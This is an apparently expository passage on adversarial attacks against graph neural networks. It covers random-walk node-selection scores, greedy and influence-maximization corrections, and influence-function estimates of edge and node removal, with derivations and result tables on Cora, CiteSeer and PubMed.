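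Two assumptions simplify this sum. One is that every path through the network's nonlinear units is active with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the others. The expected value of $\partial H_j/\partial X_i$ is then $\rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\,W$, where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices. The other is that all nodes draw their labels from one distribution, and that the model confuses any given pair of classes equally often at every node. The expected value of $a^j$ is then the same vector $c$ for every target. The expected first-order rise in loss becomes

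$$\delta_i=\rho\,c^\top W\epsilon\sum_j[M^L]_{ji}=C\sum_j[M^L]_{ji}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the model but not on $i$. If $C$ is positive, the attacker can rank the nodes by the column sums of $M^L$, which can be computed from the graph alone. This score is called the random-walk column sum (RWCS). First-order effects are additive, so the best set under this approximation is the $r$ permitted nodes with the highest scores.

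For the path $a$–$b$–$c$ and a single layer, the matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

The column sums are 5/6 for $a$, 4/3 for $b$ and 5/6 for $c$, so the attacker should perturb $b$. With one layer, a node's score is the sum of $1/d_j$ over itself and its neighbours. A node therefore scores high only if it has many neighbours with few neighbours of their own, and such low-degree targets also flip easily. Xue and colleagues use a related score for defence, which identifies nodes whose edges lead mostly to low-degree or low-similarity nodes. For very long walks on a connected graph, the column sum becomes proportional to $d_i$, so it ranks nodes by degree. The column sum also resembles PageRank, which uses an endless random walk with occasional restarts.

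### Why the loss rose more than the errors

When Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on CiteSeer with increasingly strong noise, choosing nodes by RWCS raised the loss almost linearly, and much more than choosing them by degree. Accuracy fell at first but soon levelled off.

The derivation partly explains this. When the model classifies a target correctly, the true class has the highest score, so the target's loss term and its gradient are both zero. To first order, the whole rise in loss therefore comes from targets that the model already gets wrong, and making those predictions worse adds no errors. The assumption about labels gives every target the same expected gradient, which hides this effect. Entry $k$ of $c$ is the share of nodes that the model assigns to class $k$ minus the share that belong to it. If these shares match for every class, $C$ is zero and the formula predicts no rise in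 loss for any node. It is safer to read the column sum as a measure of how widely a node's features spread.

Work on graph-level models supports that reading. *Balancing Efficiency and Expressiveness* (2025) reports an experiment on molecules in which adding a mark to one node changed the representation of the whole graph. On average, the change was largest when the most central node was marked and smallest when the least central node was. The model was untrained, so the pattern comes from the graph and the architecture. A large change in representation does not necessarily change a prediction.

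The loss measured on CiteSeer was cross-entropy, which does have a gradient at correctly classified nodes but, as in the edge attacks, can keep rising at nodes the model already gets wrong. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) replaced gradients with an evolutionary search that can optimize a non-differentiable objective directly. It lowered accuracy by about 11 per cent more on average than the best previous attack, although some of that gain may come from searching over whole edges instead of fractional ones.

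### Vulnerable functions, vulnerable sets and diminishing returns

To analyse errors directly, Ma and colleagues define a vulnerable function $g_i(S)$ for each target $i$. It equals 1 if the model misclassifies $i$ when the attacker perturbs the set $S$, and 0 otherwise. The target's vulnerable set $A_i$ is the collection of all sets $S$ for which $g_i(S)=1$. The error rate is the average

$$h(S)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i(S)$$

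Suppose perturbing node $u$ alone causes errors at targets 1 to 4, $v$ alone at targets 2 to 4, and $w$ alone at targets 5 and 6. Target 2's vulnerable set then contains $\{u\}$, $\{v\}$ and every larger set that includes either node. Ranking the nodes by their separate effects puts $u$ and $v$ first, but perturbing both causes only four errors because $u$ already causes every error that $v$ does, while perturbing $u$ and $w$ causes six.

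The general property is called submodularity, or diminishing returns. A function $h$ is submodular if adding a node $x$ to a small set raises it at least as much as adding $x$ to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$h(S\cup\{x\})-h(S)\ \ge\ h(T\cup\{x\})-h(T)\qquad\text{for } S\subseteq T,\ x\notin T$$

If such a function also never decreases as the set grows, repeatedly adding the node with the largest gain reaches at least $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

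The error rate is submodular if each error is caused by a single node, as in the example. Ma and colleagues require only that, whenever perturbing a set of two or more nodes causes errors at some targets, perturbing one suitable node from the set also causes errors at more than $r/(r+1)$ of those targets. Under this and two further assumptions, $h$ stays within a factor of $1\pm\gamma$ of a submodular function, with $\gamma<1/r$, which is close enough for a greedy search to reach a constant fraction of the optimum.

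### The greedy correction

A greedy search on $h$ itself would require the model's predictions, which the attacker can't see. The corrected method, GC-RWCS, therefore uses the random walk to guess which targets each node can affect:

1. Compute $M^4$. In each target's row, replace the 30 largest nonzero entries with 1 and everything else with 0.
2. Exclude every node whose degree exceeds $m$.
3. Score each remaining candidate by its column sum, which now counts the targets it can affect.
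4. Choose the candidate with the highest score, then remove it and its direct neighbours from the candidates.
5. Set the rows of all the targets it can affect to zero, so that no later choice gets credit for them.
6. Return to step 3 until there are $r$ nodes.

In the example, choosing $u$ sets rows 1 to 4 to zero. The score of $v$ drops from 3 to 0, while $w$ keeps its score of 2 and becomes the second choice if it isn't a neighbour of $u$. The rule that removes neighbours is based on a further guess that nearby nodes tend to affect the same targets.

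### Error rates on the citation graphs

Ma and colleagues tested the methods on a two-layer GCN and on seven-layer jumping knowledge networks (JK-Nets), which combine the outputs of all their layers. They averaged the results over 40 random splits, each with 60 per cent of the nodes for training. The table gives error rates in per cent when the attacker can't perturb the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest degree. The JK-Net in the table is the variant that concatenates its layers' outputs.

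| Graph and model | No attack | Random nodes | Highest degree | RWCS | GC-RWCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 14.4 | 18.7 | 21.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| Cora, JK-Net | 13.8 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 28.8 | 47.3 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 24.9 | 28.7 | 32.5 | 30.1 | 34.9 |
| CiteSeer, JK-Net | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 53.4 |
| PubMed, GCN | 14.3 | 18.0 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 22.7 |
| PubMed, JK-Net | 14.2 | 24.1 | 36.6 | 29.3 | 37.9 |

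RWCS does worse than degree in every row, and on the Cora JK-Net it does worse than random choice. When the attacker can't use the top 30 per cent of nodes by degree, the gap on that model widens, with RWCS causing 20.7 per cent errors and random nodes 29.3. The greedy correction removes most of this shortfall. Its advantage over degree is clear on JK-Nets for Cora and CiteSeer, but small or absent on the GCN, the architecture for which the theory holds. Noise can travel further from each chosen node in a seven-layer JK-Net, so choosing well may matter more there.

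Much of the damage doesn't depend on the choice of nodes. Perturbing random nodes adds 17.4 points of error for JK-Net on Cora, about half of what GC-RWCS adds.

The noise vector also used some information from the model under attack. Ma and colleagues averaged the model's gradients over all nodes, picked the 2 per cent of features with the largest averages (28 of Cora's 1,433) and used the signs to set the direction of the noise. They argue that an attacker could get such coarse information from knowledge of the subject. They tested this on two synthetic graphs, where the attacker knew a few important features but nothing about the trained model. GC-RWCS did best in four of six settings and nearly matched degree-based selection in the other two. The attacker also doesn't need to know the model's depth, since changing the walk length from 3 to 7 typically shifted the results by less than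 two points.

### How plausible the assumptions are

The analysis assumes that perturbing more nodes never undoes an error, but this can easily fail with tailored perturbations. In the toy model, where target $t$ averages its own value of 0 with 3, 1 and −2, lowering $a$ by 3 takes the score from 0.5 to −0.25 and flips the prediction. Raising $c$ by 3 as well returns the score to 0.5 and flips the prediction back.

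Using the same noise vector for every chosen node removes most of the problem. In a linear model, each chosen node then shifts the target's class scores in the same direction, though by different amounts. Once a correctly classified target becomes misclassified, it stays misclassified as the shift grows. But noise that favours the true class may correct a target that was misclassified from the start, so the assumption can fail for the 14 per cent of Cora test nodes that the GCN misclassifies before any attack. In a nonlinear network, it can also fail for other nodes, because the noise may switch units on or off.

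Similar nodes can receive the same noise without sharing vulnerable sets. If two neighbours have margins of 0.1 and 2, identical messages from a perturbed node may flip only the first. The noise may also push both towards the class of one of them, which strengthens that node's prediction. This is more likely on graphs where linked nodes often differ in class, unlike the citation graphs. The formal version of the assumption requires only that a set which causes an error somewhere does so for at least one target. This is true by definition, so the assumption hardly restricts anything unless the number of shared targets is large.

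The condition that single nodes account for nearly all errors is much stronger. With $r=27$ on Cora, 27/28 (96.4 per cent) of the targets misclassified when a set of nodes is perturbed must also be misclassified when one of those nodes is perturbed alone. On PubMed, where $r=197$, the share is 99.5 per cent. This condition is more plausible when the noise is strong. With weak noise, a target may be misclassified only after several perturbations combine, so perturbing more nodes can bring increasing rather than diminishing returns.

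### Influence maximization

A year later, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, replaced the guess about affected targets with an explicit threshold for each one. They average over the random activation of the nonlinear units, which makes the scores linear in the features. Target $j$ then goes wrong when

$$\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji}>\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=\frac{H_{jy_j}-H_{jk}}{(W_k-W_{y_j})^\top\epsilon}$$

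where $k$ is the class with the highest score after the attack. The left side depends only on the graph. On the right, the numerator is the target's original lead over class $k$, and the denominator is the rate at which the noise erodes that lead. Choosing $S$ to maximize the number of errors is a form of influence maximization, the problem of picking a few people in a social network so that an idea reaches as many others as possible.

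Suppose every node on the earlier path $a$–$b$–$c$ has a threshold of 0.4. Perturbing $a$ sends weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 0 to $a$, $b$ and $c$, so it causes an error only at $a$. By symmetry, perturbing $c$ causes an error only at $c$. Perturbing both sends a combined weight of 2/3 to $b$ and causes errors at all three nodes. Adding $a$ therefore causes one error on its own but two more if $c$ is already perturbed, so the error count isn't submodular. Finding the best set of nodes to perturb is NP-hard in general, even when the attacker knows every threshold.

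The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, and Ma and colleagues turn this to advantage by treating them as random. They prove that the expected number of errors is submodular if the probability density of each threshold never increases above zero. For thresholds spread evenly between some negative value and $\tau$, maximizing the expected number comes down to maximizing

$$\sum_j\min\Big(\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji},\ \tau\Big)$$

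With $\tau=0.4$ on the path, $a$ adds 0.733 if chosen first and 0.467 if chosen after $c$, so returns now diminish. Setting $\tau$ to infinity removes the cap and restores the column sum. The experiments used $\tau=0.01$, so a target counts in full once the chosen nodes supply 1 per cent of its input.

In the 2021 experiments, Ma and colleagues also stopped using the victim model's gradients and instead built the noise from 20 separately trained GCNs. They gave the noise a strength of 10, although Cora's original features are only 0 or 1. InfMax-Unif, which uses uniformly distributed thresholds, and a version with normally distributed thresholds both beat the earlier methods in 15 of 18 settings, usually by a small amount. For a GCN on Cora, InfMax-Unif raised the error rate to 31.2 per cent, compared with 30.0 for GC-RWCS and 22.4 for random nodes.

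To check the condition on the density, they trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora and plotted the thresholds of randomly chosen nodes. In most cases, the density decreased for thresholds above zero. This supports submodularity, but not using one distribution for every node, since targets with larger margins should tend to have higher thresholds.

### Later tests of node selection

*GAIM* chooses the nodes and their noise together. It trains a linear surrogate and, for each candidate node and each target in reach, calculates which feature changes would do most to flip that target's prediction. This needs no search, because in a linear model the best change moves each selected feature to its upper or lower limit. The candidate's score is the largest number of targets it can push into the same wrong class. The method therefore requires features and a trained surrogate as well as the graph.

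Its experiments include a rerun of the older methods, again with 1 per cent of the nodes selected and the top 10 per cent by degree excluded. The table gives error rates as percentages. GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Graph and model | Random nodes | Highest degree | GC-RWCS | InfMax-Unif | GAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 17.4 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 32.4 |
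| CiteSeer, GCN | 29.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| PubMed, GCN | 18.7 | 25.7 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 38.9 |
| Cora, GAT | 28.4 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 38.8 |

With a GCN on Cora and PubMed, GC-RWCS and InfMax-Unif did no better than choosing nodes at random, which contradicts the earlier results. With a GAT on Cora, they beat GAIM. These results come from a rerun by the developers of a rival method, so they aren't decisive, but the contrast suggests that the benefit of a graph-only ranking depends heavily on the model and the noise.

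GAIM's lead also comes largely from its tailored noise. In an ablation on a GCN trained on Cora, the full method produced an error rate of 32.6 per cent, while a variant that applied one global perturbation to all its chosen nodes produced 22.3 per cent. Random nodes had given 17.4 per cent, so better selection accounts for roughly 5 points and tailored noise for another 10.

Mafi and colleagues also adapted their 2026 attack for an attacker who can access only some nodes, applying the same degree rule to those nodes. They don't claim this is optimal, but it consistently beat dividing the perturbation evenly or randomly. In a separate ablation, they randomized either the division among nodes or the direction in feature space. Either change cut the damage by a factor of four to five on graphs with continuous features and reduced it to the level of random noise on graphs with binary features.

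## Estimating the effect of removals without retraining

The node-selection scores estimate the effect of changing the graph's features while the model's weights stay fixed. Directly measuring the effect of removing an edge or node when the model is retrained requires a new training run for each candidate. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate this effect from a single trained model.

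### Reweighting a training point

Suppose training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the regularized average loss over $N$ labelled points:

$$R(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss at point $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. Now give point $j$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimize $R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_j(\theta)$. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/N$ cancels the point's term in the average, which is the same as removing the point. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

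$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta)=0,\qquad H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$$

The matrix $H$ of second derivatives, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the slope and multiplying by $-1/N$ gives the estimated effect of removing the point:

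$$\hat\theta_{-j}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1N\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

Training point $j$ pulls the weights in the direction that lowers its own loss. Removing it moves the weights the other way, and further in directions where the loss is flat.

The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weighting to a complete removal. If a model's only parameter is the average of $N$ training values, the formula gives $(\hat\theta-x_j)/N$ as the change in the average when $x_j$ is removed, while the true change is $(\hat\theta-x_j)/(N-1)$. The estimate is 25 per cent too small with four values and 0.7 per cent too small with 140.

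The change in weights then gives the change in any quantity $f$ that depends on them:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-j})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top(\hat\theta_{-j}-\hat\theta)$$

If $f$ is a target's margin, an estimated drop larger than the margin means the target's predicted class should change. Most work on graphs has instead used the loss over a set of validation nodes as $f$. Either way, one can compute $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once and reuse it for every candidate removal.

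### Deleting an edge from a linear GCN

An edge has no loss term of its own to reweight. In *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, Chen and colleagues solved this problem for simple graph convolution (SGC), a GCN without nonlinearities, much like Nettack's surrogate. SGC multiplies the feature matrix $X$ by the normalized adjacency matrix $\hat A$ once per layer. After $K$ layers, row $i$ of $\hat A^KX$ is the representation $h_i$ of node $i$. Training is then logistic regression on the pairs $(h_i,y_i)$ of representations and labels. With the penalty on large weights, this regression has exactly one optimum.

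Deleting edge $e$ changes $\hat A$ and turns some of the representations $h_i$ into new ones, $h_i'$. From the point of view of the logistic regression, a training point $(h_i,y_i)$ has disappeared and another point $(h_i',y_i)$ with the same label has taken its place. Applying the influence formula to each removal and each addition gives

$$\hat\theta_{-e}-\hat\theta\approx-\frac1N\,H^{-1}\sum_{i\in\text{train}}\Big[\nabla\ell(h_i',y_i)-\nabla\ell(h_i,y_i)\Big]$$

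The new representations are exact and reflect the new degrees, so this is a structural deletion. Only the change in the weights is approximate.

A small example shows how the estimated response can differ from retraining. Two training nodes both have the representation 1, and their labels are 1 and 0. The model predicts $\theta h$ and the loss is half the squared error with no penalty, so training gives $\hat\theta=0.5$. Suppose deleting an edge lowers the first node's representation to 0.5. At $\hat\theta$, the gradient of its loss then increases by 0.125, from −0.5 to −0.375. With $H=1$ and $N=2$, the formula predicts that $\theta$ will change by −0.0625. Retraining gives $\theta=0.4$, a change of −0.1. The estimate has the right sign but is too small because $H$ comes from the old representations. The new representations give a curvature of 0.625, and dividing −0.0625 by it gives exactly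 the retrained change of −0.1.

The sum in the edge formula runs over training nodes only, so if deleting an edge changes no training node's representation, the estimated shift in the weights is zero. This probably applies to most edges on PubMed, where very few nodes have training labels. Some of these edges may still determine the prediction for a nearby test node. The fixed-model effect instead misses distant edges that affect the prediction only through training.

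### Deleting a node

Deleting a node can affect training through the lost label as well as the lost edges, so the formula has two parts:

$$\hat\theta_{-v}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1N\,H^{-1}\Big(\mathbb 1_{v\in\text{train}}\,\nabla\ell(h_v,y_v)-\sum_{\substack{i\in\text{train}\\ i\neq v}}\big[\nabla\ell(h_i',y_i)-\nabla\ell(h_i,y_i)\big]\Big)$$

The first part is the ordinary influence of a training point, and the indicator $\mathbb 1_{v\in\text{train}}$ sets it to zero for unlabelled nodes. The second part is the edge formula with all the node's edges deleted at once. (In the version that Chen and colleagues print, the first part has the opposite sign, which conflicts with a step in one of their own proofs. The signs here agree with those of Kumar and Hemachandra (2025) in *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*.)

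### What the error depends on

Chen and colleagues also bound the distance between the estimated and the true change in weights. Their proof uses an intermediate estimate, a single Newton step with the same gradients but the Hessian of the altered graph. One part of the error is the gap between this step and the retrained weights, and the other comes from using the original graph's Hessian instead of the altered graph's. In the two-node example, the second part accounts for the whole error.

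Let $g$ be the change in the average training gradient, which is $1/N$ times the sum in the edge formula. If one leaves aside factors of $N$ and assumes the worst case, in which the loss has no curvature apart from the penalty, the bound becomes

$$\text{error}\ \le\ \frac{C\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lambda^3}+\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lambda}$$

where the constant $C$ limits how quickly the curvature changes as the weights move. The bound is tighter when the penalty $\lambda$ is stronger and when the deletion changes the training nodes' gradients less. An edge between two high-degree nodes usually changes representations only slightly, so its estimate should be relatively accurate.

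Experiments on CiteSeer agreed with both predictions. As Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty, the estimates correlated less well with the results of retraining. Estimates for the 10 per cent of edges with the highest combined degree were close to the true values, but these edges also had little influence, which makes large errors less likely.

The bound gives little assurance about any particular estimate. No eigenvalue of $H$ is below $\lambda$, so the estimated shift $H^{-1}g$ can't be longer than $\lVert g\rVert/\lambda$, which is already the second term of the bound. The estimate could therefore satisfy the bound and still be worse than predicting no change. The evidence for the method's accuracy comes from comparisons with actual retraining.

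### Comparison with retraining

Chen and colleagues made these comparisons on the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. They removed edges, nodes, or only a node's loss term, retrained the SGC each time, and recorded the change in validation loss. The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual changes ranged from 0.847 to 0.981. This coefficient compares only the order of the values and equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The estimates also correlated highly with the results of retraining on three larger graphs, and for 10,000 random insertions on each of the citation graphs.

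These figures are less informative about the edges that matter most. The influences roughly follow a power law, so a few edges have large effects and most have very small ones. A rank correlation gives every edge equal weight, so it can be high even if the order of the top 50 is unreliable. It can also be high if every estimate is half the true value, because it depends only on order.

The saving in time is real but modest on graphs this small:

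| Graph | Estimating all edges | Retraining for all edges | Weights in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25 s | 371 s | 10,038 |
| CiteSeer | 46 s | 746 s | 22,224 |
| PubMed | 35 s | 900 s | 1,503 |

Retraining SGC once for each edge in Cora, to measure the exact effect of removing that edge, takes about six minutes. The time an estimate takes depends more on the size of the model than on the size of the graph, because the Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. Estimating the effect of removing a single edge took 0.0008 seconds on PubMed and 0.0097 seconds on CiteSeer, where the Hessian has about 494 million entries. A multilayer GCN has even more weights, and its Hessian may not be invertible.

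### Deleting the most influential edges and nodes

Deleting an edge with positive influence should raise the validation loss, and deleting one with negative influence should lower it. Chen and colleagues used both kinds. They used validation accuracy to choose how many edges with negative influence to delete, and deleting them raised SGC's test accuracy from 81.0 to 82.0 per cent on Cora, from 78.9 to 79.7 on PubMed and from 71.9 to 73.7 on CiteSeer. The estimates can therefore identify edges in the citation graphs that slightly harm the model.

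For an attack, Chen and colleagues computed the edges' influences on SGC, deleted the edges with the highest positive values, and measured the accuracy of an ordinary GCN. On Cora, deleting 5 per cent of the edges lowered accuracy from 81.1 to 72.8 per cent. Metattack, which differentiates through training, lowered it to 73.3 per cent. The gap was wider with smaller budgets. At 3 per cent, accuracy was 74.2 per cent under the influence-based attack and 77.1 per cent under Metattack. But the comparison restricted every method to deletions, and Metattack normally inserts edges too. The results therefore show that influence ranks existing edges well, but they don't show that it produces the stronger attack overall.

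On PubMed, deleting 1 per cent of the edges, about 443, lowered accuracy from 79.8 to 69.3 per cent. This may be because the training set has only 60 labelled nodes, so an attack on the edges around them can alter a large share of the information the model learns from.

Deleting nodes did much more damage on Cora. Chen and colleagues ranked the training nodes by estimated influence and removed the highest-ranked ones:

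| Training nodes removed | Random | Highest degree | Highest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.4 | 80.3 | 74.7 |
| 10% | 80.3 | 78.7 | 59.8 |
| 15% | 80.2 | 79.0 | 57.9 |

The values are GCN accuracies in per cent, compared with 81.1 before the attack. Every removal also takes away a training label, so the values don't show that the nodes' positions in the graph are critical. On Cora, 15 per cent of the training nodes is 21, one more than the number in each class. The attack could have deleted every label of one class, and the model would then misclassify nearly all test papers in that class. The sudden fall in accuracy between 5 and 10 per cent, when only seven more nodes are removed, would fit this explanation. Random deletion removes equally many labels but spreads them over the classes, so its small effect doesn't rule this out. Dropping the same labels while leaving the nodes and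 their edges in place would isolate the effect of losing the labels.

Kumar and Hemachandra used the node formula to find training nodes whose removal would lower the loss on 50 nodes with reliable labels, then gave those training nodes new labels. On Cora with half the training labels corrupted at random, this raised accuracy from 59.1 to 80.5 per cent. A node can therefore have a large influence mainly because its label is wrong. Correcting the label of such a node, like removing the node, would change the predictions for other nodes.

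### Parameter shift and message propagation

The derivation is difficult for an ordinary GCN because the network's loss isn't convex in its weights and because deleting an edge changes more than the weights. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems.

They start with a quantity $f(\theta,G)$ that depends on the weights and also on the graph. Its total change is approximately the sum of two effects:

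$$f(\theta',G')-f(\theta,G)\ \approx\ \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f(\theta,G)^\top(\theta'-\theta)}_{\text{parameter shift}}\ +\ \underbrace{s_e\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{uv}}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{vu}}\right)}_{\text{message propagation}}$$

Here $G'$ is the edited graph, $\theta'$ are the weights after the model responds to the edit, and $s_e$ is $-1$ for deleting the edge between $u$ and $v$ and $+1$ for inserting it. The parameter shift is the effect of the new weights on the original graph. The message-propagation term is a first-order estimate of the fixed-model effect. Heo and colleagues say earlier influence functions for graphs leave out this effect.

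In the two-node example, suppose a test node has the representation 1, and the same edge deletion lowers it to 0.5. Its score $\theta h$ falls from 0.5 to $0.4\times0.5=0.2$, a change of −0.3. The shift in $\theta$ alone accounts for −0.1, so an estimate based only on the weights would capture a third of the true change. The new representation alone accounts for −0.25. The two effects sum to −0.35, which slightly overstates the drop because each is calculated with the other factor at its old value.

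On Cora, Heo and colleagues found that the two effects were comparable in size but only weakly correlated, so ranking edges by parameter shift alone can give quite a different order from ranking them by total effect.

The message-propagation term uses the same kind of adjacency gradient as the Fast Gradient Attack, so it has the same errors, including an occasional wrong sign. Running the trained model on the edited graph would give the fixed-model effect exactly, but would take one run per candidate. This extra computation might be acceptable, since computing the parameter shift already requires the training nodes' gradients on the edited graph.

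### The proximal Bregman response function

We still have to estimate $\theta'-\theta$ when the loss isn't convex. Heo and colleagues cite three problems that Bae and colleagues identified in 2022 for neural networks in general. Retraining from a different random start can change the weights more than the edit does. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero and the first step of the derivation fails. When the Hessian can't be inverted, the usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix, which amounts to adding a penalty that wasn't there during training.

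The solution is to estimate something other than the result of retraining from scratch. Let $\theta_s$ be the trained weights, whether or not they are a minimum. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) describes where the weights go if one fine-tunes them to respond to the edit while keeping them close to $\theta_s$. For a complete edge edit, it is the minimizer of

$$\frac1N\sum_v D\big(z_v(G,\theta),\,z_v(G,\theta_s)\big)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2+\frac1N\sum_v\big[\ell_v(G',\theta)-\ell_v(G,\theta)\big]$$

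where the sums run over the training nodes, $z_v$ is the vector of class scores and $\ell_v$ is the loss at $v$. The last term rewards weights that do better on the edited graph than on the original. The middle term keeps the weights near their starting point, and the first keeps the model's outputs near theirs. It uses the Bregman divergence

$$D(z,z')=\ell(z)-\ell(z')-\nabla\ell(z')^\top(z-z')$$

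which is the amount by which the loss at $z$ exceeds a straight-line prediction made from $z'$. For cross-entropy, the true label cancels out of this expression. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old class probabilities to the new ones, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. It penalizes any change in the predictions, including changes that correct errors. Without an edit, the last term vanishes and the minimum is at $\theta_s$ by construction, so it no longer matters whether the original training had converged.

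Approximating the model's outputs as linear in the weights, and the loss as quadratic in the outputs, leads to

$$\theta'-\theta_s\approx-\frac1N\,Q^{-1}\sum_v\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_v(G',\theta_s)-\nabla_\theta\ell_v(G,\theta_s)\big]$$

This is the edge formula for SGC with the Hessian replaced by the damped Gauss–Newton matrix

$$Q=\frac1N\sum_v J_v^\top S_v J_v+\lambda I$$

$J_v$ contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the weights, and $S_v$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores even when it isn't convex in the weights, so $J_v^\top S_vJ_v$ has no negative eigenvalues. Adding $\lambda I$ then makes $Q$ invertible.

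A model with two weights whose score is their product, $ab$, shows how the Gauss–Newton matrix differs from the true Hessian. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. At $a=b=0$ the gradient is zero, but the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so this point is a saddle. Multiplying by the inverse of that Hessian can reverse the direction of the estimated shift. The derivatives of $ab$ are both zero there, so the Gauss–Newton matrix is $\lambda I$. This approximation is cruder because it omits the curvature of the scores themselves, but its curvature can't have the wrong sign.

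Even so, $Q$ is too large to store for most networks. Heo and colleagues approximate its inverse times a vector $b$ by repeating the update

$$r\leftarrow b+(I-Q)r$$

up to 10,000 times, after rescaling $Q$ so that the iteration converges. Each step needs only the product of $Q$ with a vector, which they can compute without writing out the matrix.

The same theory covers insertions, because training gradients can be computed as easily on a graph with an added edge as on one with a removed edge, and a missing edge also has an adjacency gradient. Heo and colleagues say that earlier studies had not covered insertions, although Chen and colleagues had tested their estimates on inserted edges in an appendix. Heo and colleagues' contribution is to estimate the effects of both insertions and removals for non-convex networks and to include message propagation.

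### Accuracy on non-convex networks

Heo and colleagues tested three choices of $f$ on a four-layer GCN. The first was the validation loss. The second was a measure of over-squashing, in which information from distant nodes is lost as it passes through the network. This measure is how much each node's representation changes when the features of all nodes exactly $L$ hops away are set to zero, where $L$ is the number of layers. The third was Dirichlet energy, the average squared distance between the representations of adjacent nodes. Low energy indicates over-smoothing, in which the representations become too similar to tell apart.

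On Cora, the new estimates correlated at up to 0.95 with the measured changes. The earlier method, which Heo and colleagues call GIF (graph influence function), had correlations of 0.09 for over-squashing and 0.14 for Dirichlet energy. For two-layer GAT and ChebNet models, and for four more graphs, the new method's correlations stayed above 0.8.

These numbers are less directly comparable than they appear because the "actual" change was measured differently for each method. For GIF, it came from retraining on the edited graph from the original random start. For the new method, it came from fine-tuning the trained weights on the PBRF objective, which is the quantity the formula approximates. A correlation of 0.95 therefore shows that the linear and quadratic approximations work well, but not that the method predicts full retraining equally well.

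GIF's low correlations for over-squashing and Dirichlet energy could come from non-convexity, from GIF's omission of the graph's direct effect on these measures, or from both. For example, deleting an edge removes a pair of adjacent nodes from the Dirichlet average even if no weight changes.

Kumar and Hemachandra provide some evidence that non-convexity alone doesn't make the estimates useless. They applied the formulas of Chen and colleagues to a GCN with one hidden layer and a nonlinearity. When they removed single nodes, the predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.70 to 0.86 across runs, even when training had not reached a strict minimum. Node removal is an easier test in one respect, because much of the effect may come from losing the node's label, which the ordinary influence function covers.

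The choice of $f$ also changes which edges look harmful. In a graph of two dense clusters joined by a few edges, Heo and colleagues found that the connecting edges reduce over-squashing but increase over-smoothing. On real graphs, edits that improved either measure didn't consistently improve accuracy. Edits chosen to lower the validation loss raised the GCN's test accuracy on Cora from 81.0 to 82.1 per cent after retraining. The gains on CiteSeer and PubMed were smaller than the variation between runs.

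On average over many edits, inserting an edge between two nodes of the same class was better for validation loss than inserting one between nodes of different classes. Deleting an edge was better when its endpoints had different classes than when they shared one. Both patterns held on three graphs where neighbours usually share a class and on three where they usually don't. The result fits the tendency of many attacks to connect nodes of different classes.

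### Why the two attack tables differ

Both papers used their estimates to attack a GCN on Cora. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after each attack changed 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the edges.

| Experiment | Attack | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 81.1 before attack | DICE | 79.9 | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| | Metattack | 79.6 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| | Influence on SGC | 77.3 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
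| Heo and colleagues, 81.0 before attack | DICE | 80.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| | PR-BCD | 80.6 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| | GIF | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| | New influence function | 80.2 | 79.1 | 78.4 |

The earlier influence method lowers accuracy by more than eight points in one experiment and by less than half a point in the other. The new method, which is supposed to be more accurate, lowers accuracy far less than the earlier method did in its original test. DICE, a simple baseline that normally deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, leaves accuracy at 80.0 per cent in both experiments, so the two GCNs seem unlikely to differ greatly in general fragility.

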